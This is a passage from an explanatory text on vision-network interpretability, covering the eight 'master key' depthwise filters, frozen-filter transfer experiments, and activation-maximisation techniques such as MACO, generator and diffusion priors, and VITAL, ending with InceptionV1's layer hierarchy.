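- depthwise-separable: 49 × 96 + 96² = 4,704 + 9,216 = 13,920

Designers adopted depthwise filters for efficiency, particularly on phones, but these filters also help anyone trying to explain a network. Each one is a single grid of weights, so people can view it as a small greyscale image, even in the last layer.

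Much of the work on canonical filters uses ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of networks that combines convolutions with design ideas from vision transformers. Only the depthwise step in a ConvNeXt block combines information from different positions. Babaiee and colleagues sampled filters from the first, middle and last layers of a ConvNeXt and of HorNet, a depthwise network with quite different blocks, and saw similar patterns throughout. Their "master key filters hypothesis" is that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend towards them regardless of dataset, task or architecture.

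### The search for eight filters

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tried to find the smallest such set. They collected the 7×7 depthwise filters from publicly available trained networks, shifted each filter so that its weights summed to zero, and scaled it to length 1. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, to encode each filter as a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding 50 evenly spaced numbers gave 50 candidate filters.

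The next step was to replace every filter in a trained network with the best-fitting candidate. A candidate x could be multiplied by a number a and have a constant b added to all its weights, with a and b chosen to bring ax + b as close as possible to the trained filter y. Because each candidate sums to zero and has length 1, the least-squares answer is short:

a = x · y, b = the mean of y

For a three-weight filter y = (−2, 0, 5) and the candidate x = (−1, 0, 1)/√2, a = 7/√2 and b = 1. The replacement ax + b is (−3.5, 0, 3.5) + 1 = (−2.5, 1, 4.5), which differs from y by 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The program repeats the calculation for each candidate and keeps the closest.

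Both adjustments make the set look smaller. A negative *a* turns a dark-to-light edge detector into a light-to-dark one, so the two count as one filter. This is harmless, because the pointwise weights could apply the same factor. The constant *b* is more of a problem. Adding *b* to every weight in a filter adds *b* times the sum of the inputs under it to the output, which is a blur over the whole 7×7 window. Each replacement is therefore a mixture of a candidate and a uniform filter, and the count leaves out the uniform filter.

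Finally, the researchers shortened the list with a greedy search on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They removed each of the 50 candidates in turn, measured the network's accuracy without it, permanently dropped the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and repeated the process. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates remained and fell steeply below about eight. They then generated four close variants of each of the best ten and ran the search again, which left eight. A search on the smaller Pico version produced a similar set.

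The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies after replacement, without retraining. Each network still has its own a and b for every filter.

| | ConvNeXt V2 Pico | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained filters in the network | 2,944 | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original accuracy | 80.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced candidates | 75.0% | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
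| 10 evenly spaced candidates | 23.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 from the greedy search | 73.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random filters | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

The results in the Tiny column are biased in favour of the eight filters, because the search maximised accuracy on that network. Huge and HorNet are fairer tests, and their results are still impressive. Replacing almost 50,000 filters in Huge with eight shapes lowers its accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, though that means about a quarter more mistakes (17.2% instead of 13.7%).

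The random filters are a weak comparison. They scored 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve, but they had little chance of doing better. A random zero-sum pattern of 49 weights captures on average 1/48 of a trained filter's pattern, measured by squared weights, and the best of eight typically captures about 7%. The random filters' failure shows that not every replacement works, but it doesn't show that the eight canonical filters are the only good set. Ten evenly spaced candidates, all of them realistic filter shapes, did nearly as badly as random ones in Tiny and Huge, so the choice of shapes matters. A more demanding comparison would use eight shapes picked by another sensible method, such as the leading eigenvectors.

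### What the eight filters compute

Babaiee and colleagues print all eight grids in full, and most are easy to interpret. Filter 5 has a central row of 0.20, 0.20, 0.54, −0.03, −0.53, −0.20, −0.22, which makes it a broad detector of vertical edges. Filter 6 does the same for horizontal edges. Filters 1 to 4 are more compact and mostly subtract one position from its neighbour. In filter 2, the two largest weights are −0.46 at the centre and 0.85 just to the right. Filter 7 has 0.98 at the centre and slightly negative weights elsewhere, so it passes its channel on almost unchanged but slightly sharper. Filter 8 is a small blob that blurs its channel.

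These resemble operations that image-processing engineers were using long before deep learning. The theory behind them, scale-space theory, concerns how to represent an image at different levels of blur. It starts from requirements such as treating all directions alike and never creating new detail when blurring, and derives from them the Gaussian, or bell curve, and its derivatives. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, fitted formulas of this kind to the eight grids. Their basic ingredient is a version of the Gaussian for whole-pixel positions:

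T(n; σ) = exp(−σ²) · Iₙ(σ²)

where n is the distance from the centre in pixels, σ is the amount of blur and Iₙ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function. A two-dimensional blur multiplies a horizontal T by a vertical one. Filter 8 is such a blur. Filters 5 and 6 take the difference between the positions on either side of the centre after blurring, filters 1 to 4 take the difference between adjacent positions, and filter 7 sharpens by subtracting a second derivative.

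For filter 8, the fitted σ is about 0.6 pixels. The formula then gives T(0) = 0.72 and T(1) = 0.13, so each position next to the centre should have about 18% of the centre's weight. In the grid, the centre is 0.92, its four neighbours are about 0.16 and the background is about −0.04. If we add 0.04 to every value to bring the background to zero, the ratio of each neighbour to the centre is 0.20 to 0.96, or 21%.

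Other filters fit less well. A pure horizontal derivative should ignore brightness that changes only vertically, but filter 2 responds to it almost 30% as strongly as it does to horizontal change, and filter 3 has a similar error of about 12%. When Lindeberg and colleagues put the idealised filters into a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny without retraining, the best version reached 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the extracted filters. Gaussian derivatives describe the family fairly well, but the network's other weights depend on details that the formulas leave out.

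In the same work, 4,176 of Tiny's 6,624 filters fall under filter 8, the blur, and another 915 under filter 7. More than three-quarters of the spatial filters therefore just smooth a channel or pass it on nearly intact. Filter 6 accounts for 705 and filter 5 for 154, while the four tight difference filters together account for 674.

None of the eight filters is curved or shaped like an object part such as an ear or a wheel. If a depthwise network contains curve detectors like those a later section describes in InceptionV1, it has to build them from several channels or layers. Plotting the filter applied to a deep channel may show only that the network blurs that channel slightly, not what the channel detects.

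### Are deep filters specialised?

The master key hypothesis conflicts with a common belief that filters are general in early layers and specialised in late ones. That belief draws heavily on a 2014 experiment by Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson, which Babaiee and colleagues describe and repeat. The 2014 team divided ImageNet into man-made and natural classes and trained a network on the man-made half. They copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the natural half. If the copied filters were general, the new network should have done as well as one trained on natural classes from the start. But accuracy fell further with each layer they copied beyond the third.

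When Babaiee and colleagues did this with ConvNeXt Tiny, they copied and froze only the depthwise filters, and accuracy did not fall at any depth. A network trained normally on the natural half reached 86.9%, and so did one whose depthwise filters were all copied from a network trained on the man-made half. Shuffling the copied filters between layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Repeating the filters from the first three layers through the rest of the network did not lower it at all.

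They also tried ResNet50, a network with ordinary convolutions and shortcut connections around its blocks. With all 49 convolutional layers copied, it kept 92.5% of its accuracy, equivalent to a fall from 80% to 74%. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, close to the share the 2014 network kept. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if deep layers were inherently specialised, the deeper and more accurate networks should show more specialisation, but they show less. The experiment does not rule out another explanation, that large networks learn so many features that enough of them happen to suit a new task.

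The ConvNeXt and 2014 results are less contradictory than they appear, because the experiments copied different things. Copying an ordinary convolutional layer transfers both its spatial shapes and its channel mixing, while copying only depthwise filters leaves every pointwise weight free to adapt to the new classes. The channel mixing in deep layers could therefore be thoroughly specialised, and those layers would still pass the ConvNeXt test.

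Babaiee and colleagues also tested this by copying the pointwise layers and training everything else, but the results are hard to interpret. Accuracy generally fell, even when the copied layers came from an earlier run of the same network on the same data. In one such test, on food photographs, a small ConvNeXt dropped from 87.6% to 63.6%. Specialisation cannot explain that drop, since the task had not changed. The researchers suspect that the remaining layers adapt poorly to frozen weights that were tuned to work with different layers.

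Their transfers between datasets also count against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which all depthwise filters converge on the same set and their origin should not matter. Filters from a network trained on about 2,000 flower photographs lowered accuracy on the food photographs by 8.2 points compared with the food network's own. Filters from the food network raised accuracy on cats and dogs by 9.5 points. The size of the source dataset predicted success better than its subject did, so perhaps networks approach the shared shapes only when they have enough data.

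### Training around fixed filters

Replacing a trained network's filters without retraining tests whether they resemble the substitutes, because all the other weights remain tuned to the originals. Researchers have also set and frozen filters before training, then trained only the remaining weights. Good accuracy then shows that a network can work with those filters, but not that it would have learned them.

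On this test, the eight filters do almost as well as fully trained ones. In the 2025 search paper, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7% with the eight filters frozen and the constants b as the only trainable filter weights. With all filters trainable it reached 82.5%, or 82.9% after an extra round of pretraining. HorNet Tiny reached 81.8% with the eight frozen, against 82.3% normally. Those are single runs, but Lindeberg and colleagues repeated the Tiny comparison three times and got 82.70% with the eight frozen and 82.79% with trainable filters, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Their idealised Gaussian filters reached 82.5%. The same formulas had reached only 65.7% in an already trained network, so training the other weights around them compensated for most of the misfit. However, these later runs still relied on earlier training, because they assigned filters to channels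 by following a fully trained network and took their other starting weights from pretraining.

The eight frozen filters were most useful when data was scarce. A small ConvNeXt trained from scratch on 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs got 36.3% right with trainable filters, 56.0% with frozen filters copied from an ImageNet network, and 66.4% with the eight filters. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight filters did slightly worse than ordinary training (96.3% against 96.9%). Having fewer weights to fit probably explains part of the gain on small datasets, but not all of it, because the copied filters were also frozen and did worse than the eight.

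In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. The work was already circulating in 2022, before the master key hypothesis existed. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the resulting networks came close to fully trained ones, and the gap closed as they added channels. Networks with random channel mixing and trained spatial filters did far worse.

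Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Their ResNets had nine 3×3 filters for each input channel. Nine random 3×3 grids can almost always be combined into any other 3×3 grid, so with a linear pointwise step the trained mixing could reproduce any ordinary 3×3 convolution. The random filters could make training harder, but they did not rule out any of these convolutions. The result for ConvMixer, a depthwise network, is more informative because each channel had only one 8×8 filter. Even there, the comparison is uneven because mixing weights outnumber spatial ones. In a layer with 768 channels and 7×7 depthwise filters, for example, 94% of the weights are mixing weights.

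Accuracy depends on which filters are frozen. It fell considerably when Cazenavette and colleagues gave all channels of a ResNet the same nine random filters. Box filters, which average over a region, did even worse, and identity filters, which leave each channel unchanged, failed badly. The researchers argue that varied random filters respond to many spatial frequencies, from fine detail to broad shading, and that the mixing then selects the useful responses. This cannot fully explain the result for the nine shared filters, because they can in principle still combine into any 3×3 shape. They may be harder to train with.

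So the high accuracy of networks trained around the eight filters is weak evidence that those shapes are special. The replacement results and the visible resemblance between the filters are better evidence. A direct comparison would require training the same ConvNeXt around eight frozen random shapes, but Babaiee and colleagues used random filters only in the test without retraining.

Guth and Ménard give further reason to examine a network's channel mixing to find what it has learned. They built a version of VGG in which every channel had ten frozen spatial filters, the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives, and it recovered most of the normal performance. With the spatial part fixed, they could compare the channel weights of different networks. They ran the same images through both networks and found the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other, which removed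 the arbitrary choice of axes. After alignment, networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar mixing in early and middle layers, but the similarity faded towards the output. Networks trained on true and on random labels had a mixing similarity of only about 0.2, on a scale from 0 for unrelated weights to 1 for weights that are the same up to sampling noise, even though both kinds of training produce nearly the same spatial eigenvectors.

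Direct evidence for the eight shapes comes only from networks with 7×7 depthwise filters, mainly ConvNeXt and HorNet trained on photographs. For ordinary convolutions, the VGG results support a looser claim that the filters vary along the same few patterns. An ordinary layer can have a different filter shape for every pair of input and output channels, so the shapes need not fall into eight groups. Vision transformers mostly combine positions by self-attention, whose weights are recalculated for each image, so self-attention has no stored spatial filters to compare.

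## Making an image that a unit responds to

When a unit's weights are too hard to interpret, a researcher can start from an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels until the unit responds strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named this activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). The search covers all possible images, so it doesn't need the training data. The main difficulty is that, with no limit on the search, many of the images that activate a deep unit most strongly look like noise.

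### Climbing the gradient

The general problem is to find

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that is high for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes:

1. Start from a blank image or random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute a(x) − λR(x).
3. Work backwards to find how that value would change with each pixel (the gradient).
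4. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the value: x ← x + η(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x)), where η is the step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the value hardly rises or a fixed number of steps has passed.

The simplest case has a known answer. Take a two-pixel image, a unit with a(x) = w · x and w = (3, 4), and a penalty term of 0.5‖x‖², half the sum of the squared pixels. The gradient of the whole expression is w − x. With steps of 0.1 from a blank image:

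- first step: (0, 0) + 0.1 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4)
- second step: (0.3, 0.4) + 0.1 × (2.7, 3.6) = (0.57, 0.76)

Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the image reaches about (1.95, 2.61) after ten steps and converges to (3, 4), which has the same proportions as the weights. Without the penalty, the image would keep these proportions but grow by (0.3, 0.4) at every step without limit.

Erhan and colleagues controlled the image's growth by rescaling it after each step to the average length of the images in their dataset. Simonyan and colleagues instead penalised the image's squared length, and applied the method to the class scores of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They started from a blank image and added the average training image to the result.

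Above the first layer, a unit has no single set of weights to draw. Near any one image, a ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum, but the weights change as units switch on and off. The expression being maximised can also have several peaks. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of 3x₁ and 4x₂, as max pooling would. With the same penalty, the expression has a peak of 4.5 at (3, 0) and another of 8 at (0, 4). An ascent that starts from (1, 0.5) ends at the lower peak.

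Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by trying nine random starts for each unit in small three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units in the layer and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. These findings held less well for larger networks trained on photographs.

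### Why plain ascent produces noise

In a large network, ascent without a good penalty fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns. One reason is that an image contains so many numbers, 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 would change the activation by 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by about 15, and a person would barely notice the difference. Drawing a recognisable object requires coordinated changes to many neighbouring pixels, and the objective does not reward coordination itself. The same sensitivity produces adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network give the wrong answer.

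The network's layout also adds patterns to the gradient. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time. Its windows cover pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on, so pixels 3 and 5 are each in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 are each in one. If all the weights and the gradients arriving from the layer above are equal, the gradient from pixel 2 onwards follows the pattern 1, 2, 1, 2. Ascent adds these stripes to the image at every step, regardless of what the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* attributes much of the noise to this effect, in both convolutions and pooling. If the ascent runs for long enough, some of what the unit responds to usually appears too, obscured by the fine patterns.

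### Penalties and random shifts

The squared-length penalty keeps pixel values moderate but does not depend on how they are arranged. Fine stripes, such as the row (1, −1, 1, −1), have the same length as an edge, such as (1, 1, −1, −1). A smoothness penalty called total variation can add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which come to 12 for the stripes and 4 for the edge.

That penalty also discourages real edges. A sharp step of 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1, while a gradual ramp of 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a penalty of only ⅓. If a unit responds equally to both, the ascent will produce the blurred one. Blurring the image after each step has much the same effect because it penalises higher frequencies more. A bilateral filter preserves strong edges better because it mainly averages pixels of similar brightness. Yosinski and colleagues combined several penalties of this kind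 and judged the resulting images clearer than earlier ones.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which still activate the unit after such changes build up. For a unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), matching stripes give an activation of 4, but the same stripes shifted by one pixel give −4, so the average over the two positions is 0. For a unit with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), a wide edge gives 4 when centred and 2 when shifted by one pixel either way, an average of 2.7. The random shifts therefore keep wide edges and suppress fine stripes, and would do so even if the first unit were a real detector of fine stripes and the stripes were the correct answer.

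Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give their full recipe in *Feature Visualization*. At each of 2,560 steps they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. They used these settings because they gave good pictures, not because they had derived them from a theory of the network.

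### Building the image from waves

Any image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. In photographs the broad waves, which carry shading and large shapes, are much stronger than the fine ones. *Feature Visualization* takes advantage of this by adjusting the waves rather than the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z)

Here z holds the numbers that the ascent adjusts, s holds each wave's typical strength, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and F⁻¹ (the inverse Fourier transform) adds up the waves to make an image.

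Suppose a broad wave has s = 10, a fine wave has s = 1, and strengthening either by 1 would raise the activation by 1. If the program adjusted the strengths directly, a step size of 0.1 would add 0.1 to each. With the scaling, the gradient for the broad wave's z is 10, so the same step size raises that z by 1 and the wave's strength by 10. The fine wave still gains 0.1, so here the ascent builds up broad shapes a hundred times faster than fine detail. The recipe also separates the colours, because red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

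A change of coordinates, known as preconditioning, does not move the peaks, so in principle it should not bias the result. In practice, the ascent never reaches a peak. Olah and colleagues found that the images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and they could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it towards different peaks. Either way, the final image depends partly on when the researcher stops.

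### Deeper networks and vision transformers

These techniques worked well on InceptionV1 and on VGG networks, but not on much deeper networks or on vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that no number of random transformations solved the problem. They used the wave method to make ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes. They found that the fine waves in these images were far stronger than in photographs. Images made from older networks did not have this excess.

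Their own method, MACO, prevents the excess by fixing the strength of every wave. A wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets the position of its crests. MACO sets the magnitudes to their averages over a collection of natural images such as ImageNet and lets the ascent adjust only the phases:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))

The ascent can shift each wave sideways, which changes its phase, but can't change its strength, or magnitude. Shifting is enough to draw shapes, because many waves that line up at one place produce an edge there. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because experiments on human vision found that people recognise objects more by phase than by magnitude. With the magnitudes fixed, they needed only 256 steps and two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

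They compared the methods on 500 class images per network. FID uses another network's activations to measure how far a set of images is from real photographs, and lower values are better. For the vision transformer, FID was 242 with MACO, 258 with the earlier wave method and 269 with direct pixel adjustment. Six other classifiers assigned 48% to 84% of the transformer's MACO images to the intended class, against 25% to 62% for the wave method. The classifier comparison is more useful, because images can get a better FID just by having the statistics of photographs, and MACO fixes some of those statistics in advance.

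Natural-looking images did not activate the target most strongly. In a test on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the complete method gave a class score of 5.1 and an FID of 211. Without the transparency mask, cropping and noise, the class score rose to 11.7 and the FID to 325. The mask, which fades out parts of the picture that the ascent barely influenced, had little effect on either number. MACO also cannot draw a pattern made mostly of fine waves, even if a unit responds to exactly that pattern. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images may need to depart from the natural spectrum to show a misleading cue that a network has learned.

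In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues adapted activation maximisation to vision transformers. They found abstract patterns in early layers and objects in late ones, as in convolutional networks. In transformers trained, like CLIP, to match images with text, they found units that respond to concepts rather than particular visual features.

A single unit may be a poor target in a transformer. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took the six units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, made a MACO image that activated all six, and checked whether the image preserved the information behind the prediction. The classifier's top-1 accuracy on these images was 0.92 for a ResNet-50 but 0.11 for a vision transformer. When they used six features from a sparse autoencoder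 instead of raw units, accuracy rose to 0.99 for the transformer and fell to 0.83 for the ResNet. MACO can therefore work on the transformer, but six raw units carry too little of the evidence for a prediction, whereas each sparse-autoencoder feature is a pattern across many units.

### What to maximise

The same ascent can work on any differentiable quantity. In the table, A[i, j, d] is the activation at position (i, j) in channel d of a layer, and a(x) is the list of all the layer's activations.

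| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A[i, j, d] | a pattern at one position |
| Channel | Σ A[i, j, d] over all positions | the pattern repeated across the image |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ A[i, j, d]² over positions and channels | anything the layer responds to strongly |
| Class score | S_c | evidence for class c |
| Class probability | P_c | class c, or the absence of other classes |
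| Direction v | v · a(x) | a combination of units |
| Whole activation vector | −‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖² | what the layer retains of the image x₀ |

DeepDream, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, became famous for its hallucinatory pictures. It exaggerates what a layer already detects in an image because it maximises the squares of the layer's activations. The gradient of A² is 2A times the gradient of A, so the gradient is multiplied by 8 for an activation of 4, but only by 2 for an activation of 1. If the ascent starts from a photograph of a cloud that slightly resembles a dog, the units that respond to dogs start with higher activations, and each step widens the gap. The resulting image shows what the layer can detect but does not isolate any one unit.

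*Feature Visualization* agrees with Simonyan and colleagues that class scores give better pictures than probabilities, but suggests another possible reason, that probabilities are harder to optimise. The derivative of a softmax probability P with respect to its class's score supports this idea. It equals P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001, roughly where an ascent from noise would begin in a network with 1,000 classes. However, optimising a related quantity that avoids part of this problem did not seem to help, so the explanation remains open.

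Combinations of units, called directions, matter because networks spread information over many units. For example, Olah and colleagues added together a unit that responds to black and white and a unit that responds to mosaics, and got an image of a black-and-white mosaic. They found that images made for random directions often look meaningful too, though less often than images made for single units. The activation atlas makes images for averages of real activations in the same way.

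Feature inversion uses the whole activation vector of a photograph as the target, to find out what a layer has discarded. Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of two pixels, x₁ + x₂, and the original image is (3, 1). The images (1, 3), (4, 0) and (2, 2) all match its activation of 4. A weak penalty on length will select (2, 2). The two pixels in this reconstruction are equally bright because of the penalty, since the layer determines only their sum. Fel and colleagues used MACO to invert the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer, and the images keep the meaning of the originals but lose some of their content. MACO supplied the details that replaced the lost content, so viewers should not attribute them to the transformer.

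### Several images for one unit

A single ascent finds one peak, as in the example with peaks at (3, 0) and (0, 4). Repeating the ascent from new random noise may lead to the same peak. To find others, one can group the real images that activate a unit and start a separate ascent from each group. *Feature Visualization* instead makes several images at once and adds a diversity term that increases as the images become more different.

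To measure the difference, the program first computes a table for each image, the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

G[c, d] = Σ A[i, j, c] · A[i, j, d], summed over positions (i, j)

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images. Images count as different if they contain different mixtures of patterns. Moving a pattern to another corner is not enough, because G sums over positions.

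The original image for one InceptionV1 channel showed the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples that activated the channel most strongly included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur, which supported this broader reading. For another channel, the method produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which don't fit a single description.

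The diversity term can also create meaningless differences. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and the images may not separate a unit's responses as a person would. A channel that responds to balls may produce images that mix football and golf-ball textures rather than one image of each. It therefore makes sense to treat each new image as a guess and check it against real examples, as Olah and colleagues did with the fur.

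### Letting another network supply the realism

The strongest remedy for noise is to have a second network draw the image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers y (a code) into a realistic picture. The ascent adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

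y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient passes back through the network under study, then through the generator to the code. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within the range that real images produce. The generator can produce little except realistic images, so its pictures of lamps, birds and candles look almost like photographs.

When a generator network produces the image, it is hard to know whether a detail came from the unit or the generator. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might add grass even if the unit did not respond to it.

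One test of how much the generator imposes on the pictures used three networks, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes plus 1,000 altered copies. The copies had the quarters of each photograph shuffled for the first network, the colour channels swapped for the second, and the photographs blurred for the third. The same generator then produced jumbled objects, odd colours and blur for the altered classes, and normal-looking pictures for the ordinary ones. Global structure, colour and sharpness therefore depend largely on the unit. The test does not settle the question about the grass, because that question concerns objects that appear together.

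In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues investigated why the "school bus" images often showed only part of a bus, pushed to one side. Only 2% of the training photographs in that class showed a whole bus in a standard view. When they moved those photographs to a separate class and retrained the network, the images for the new class showed complete buses with wheels and windows. The odd framing had come from the training data, not from the generator or the ascent.

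The generator had learned to reconstruct images from the activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and it produced its best pictures for CaffeNet units. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet units and worse still for units in a 50-layer ResNet. A poor picture of a ResNet unit might therefore reflect a mismatch between the generator and the network rather than a property of the unit.

### Matching real photographs

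Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, avoid generators for this reason but still use real images. They adjust an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, rather than maximising the target. The references are random photographs of the class being visualised or, for an internal unit, the image patches that activate it most strongly.

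To compare distributions, the program sorts the activations in each channel and takes the squared differences between values of equal rank. Suppose a reference channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 6 at four positions, so its pattern appears about once. A generated image with the values 0, 1, 2 and 5 has an average squared difference of 0.75. An image that repeats the pattern everywhere, with 5, 5, 5 and 5, has an average of 16.75. Plain activation maximisation favours such repetition, especially for a channel target, while VITAL discourages it unless the photographs repeat the pattern too. For internal units, the program also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target, so that the image generated for a beak detector does not include the grass behind many birds.

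VITAL's images are far easier to recognise than MACO's. For one large vision transformer, CLIP identified the class in 68% of VITAL's images, 4% of MACO's and 65% of real photographs. The transformer assigned 99.8% of VITAL's images and 44% of MACO's to the right class. MACO performed much worse here than in Fel and colleagues' tests, but the two groups used different networks and image sizes, and such images are sensitive to these settings.

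Because VITAL copies the statistics of school-bus photographs, its image should look like a school bus whichever of those statistics the class score depends on, so the resemblance doesn't show which ones matter. Weighting by contribution reduces this problem but depends on accurate estimates of contribution. For internal units, VITAL also shares the main weakness of top-activating examples, since its reference patches leave out whatever activates the unit less strongly. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL takes two to three minutes for an internal unit and about 40 seconds for a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

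### Diffusion models as priors

Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps, are now the usual generators. Some methods control them through text. *DEXTER* (2025) starts from the words "A picture of a", uses a language model to fill in the blanks that follow, generates an image from the sentence, and adjusts the learned part of the prompt according to how strongly the image activates the chosen unit. This produces a readable description along with the image. However, the method can only find images that a prompt can produce, and many units respond to textures or shapes that have no name.

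Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore let the unit guide the diffusion model directly. They begin by pointing out that every penalty is a hidden assumption about what images are like. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is a prior, which gives how likely each image is before the unit's response is taken into account. For the squared-length penalty, the prior is a bell curve centred on the blank image.

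They also argue that the most probable image may be unlike almost every image the distribution produces. If each of 150,528 pixel values comes independently from a standard bell curve, the most probable image is blank. Yet nearly every image drawn at random has a length close to 388, the square root of 150,528, and looks like static. The most probable image can be just as unrepresentative under a better prior.

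Zhou and colleagues draw samples instead of searching for a peak. They take the distribution of natural images, p(x), and tilt it towards images that activate the target:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

Suppose 90% of images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Raising β makes strong responses more common without excluding weaker ones. To sample from q, the method runs the diffusion model's estimate of the finished image through the network under study at each step, then shifts the noisy image slightly in the direction that would raise the activation.

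They tried this on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, using a variant of a sparse autoencoder. With the methods tuned to similar activations (16.2 for theirs and 16.5 for MACO), their pictures scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO's scored 0.42. Human raters judged how clearly each set of four pictures shared a meaning, and scored theirs 2.9 out of 4 and MACO's 1.9. Neither result shows that the feature responds to that shared meaning, since a diffusion model makes clear pictures of almost anything. The method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary gradient ascent.

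Another of their experiments shows how much the prior can affect the picture. They guided the diffusion model with one feature and a fixed text description at the same time. As they strengthened the text's influence, the CLIP score for agreement with the text rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Pictures of different things can therefore activate the same feature about equally, and the subject of a realistic picture with a high activation may come from the text guidance rather than the feature. Making pictures of the same feature with several priors would help to separate the two influences, because details that disappear when the prior changes probably don't come from the feature.

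## What the images revealed inside vision networks

The details of a realistic image can come from the prior, so conclusions about a network's structure drawn from such images need other evidence too. Researchers have collected the most such evidence for InceptionV1, the Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In 2020 a group at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits articles, which combine images of InceptionV1's units with the weights between them. In these articles, a unit is a whole channel, because all positions in a channel share the same filters.

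### The hierarchy in InceptionV1

The lowest layers of InceptionV1 mostly detect edges and contrasts of colour. For the nine layers above them, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* displays an image for every channel:

| Layer | What the images show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | textures, more complex in 3b but still local | |
| 4a | complex patterns and some parts of objects | dog eyes, bookshelves |
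| 4b | parts of objects, some with their surroundings | billiard balls, trees against sky and ground |
| 4c | objects and scenes | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leads |
| 4d | more specific parts, and the first mixtures of unrelated things | dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | particular species, and more mixtures | turtle shells, cat fur |
| 5a | specific objects, in images that are harder to interpret | candles, traffic lights |
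| 5b | mostly nonsensical collages | |

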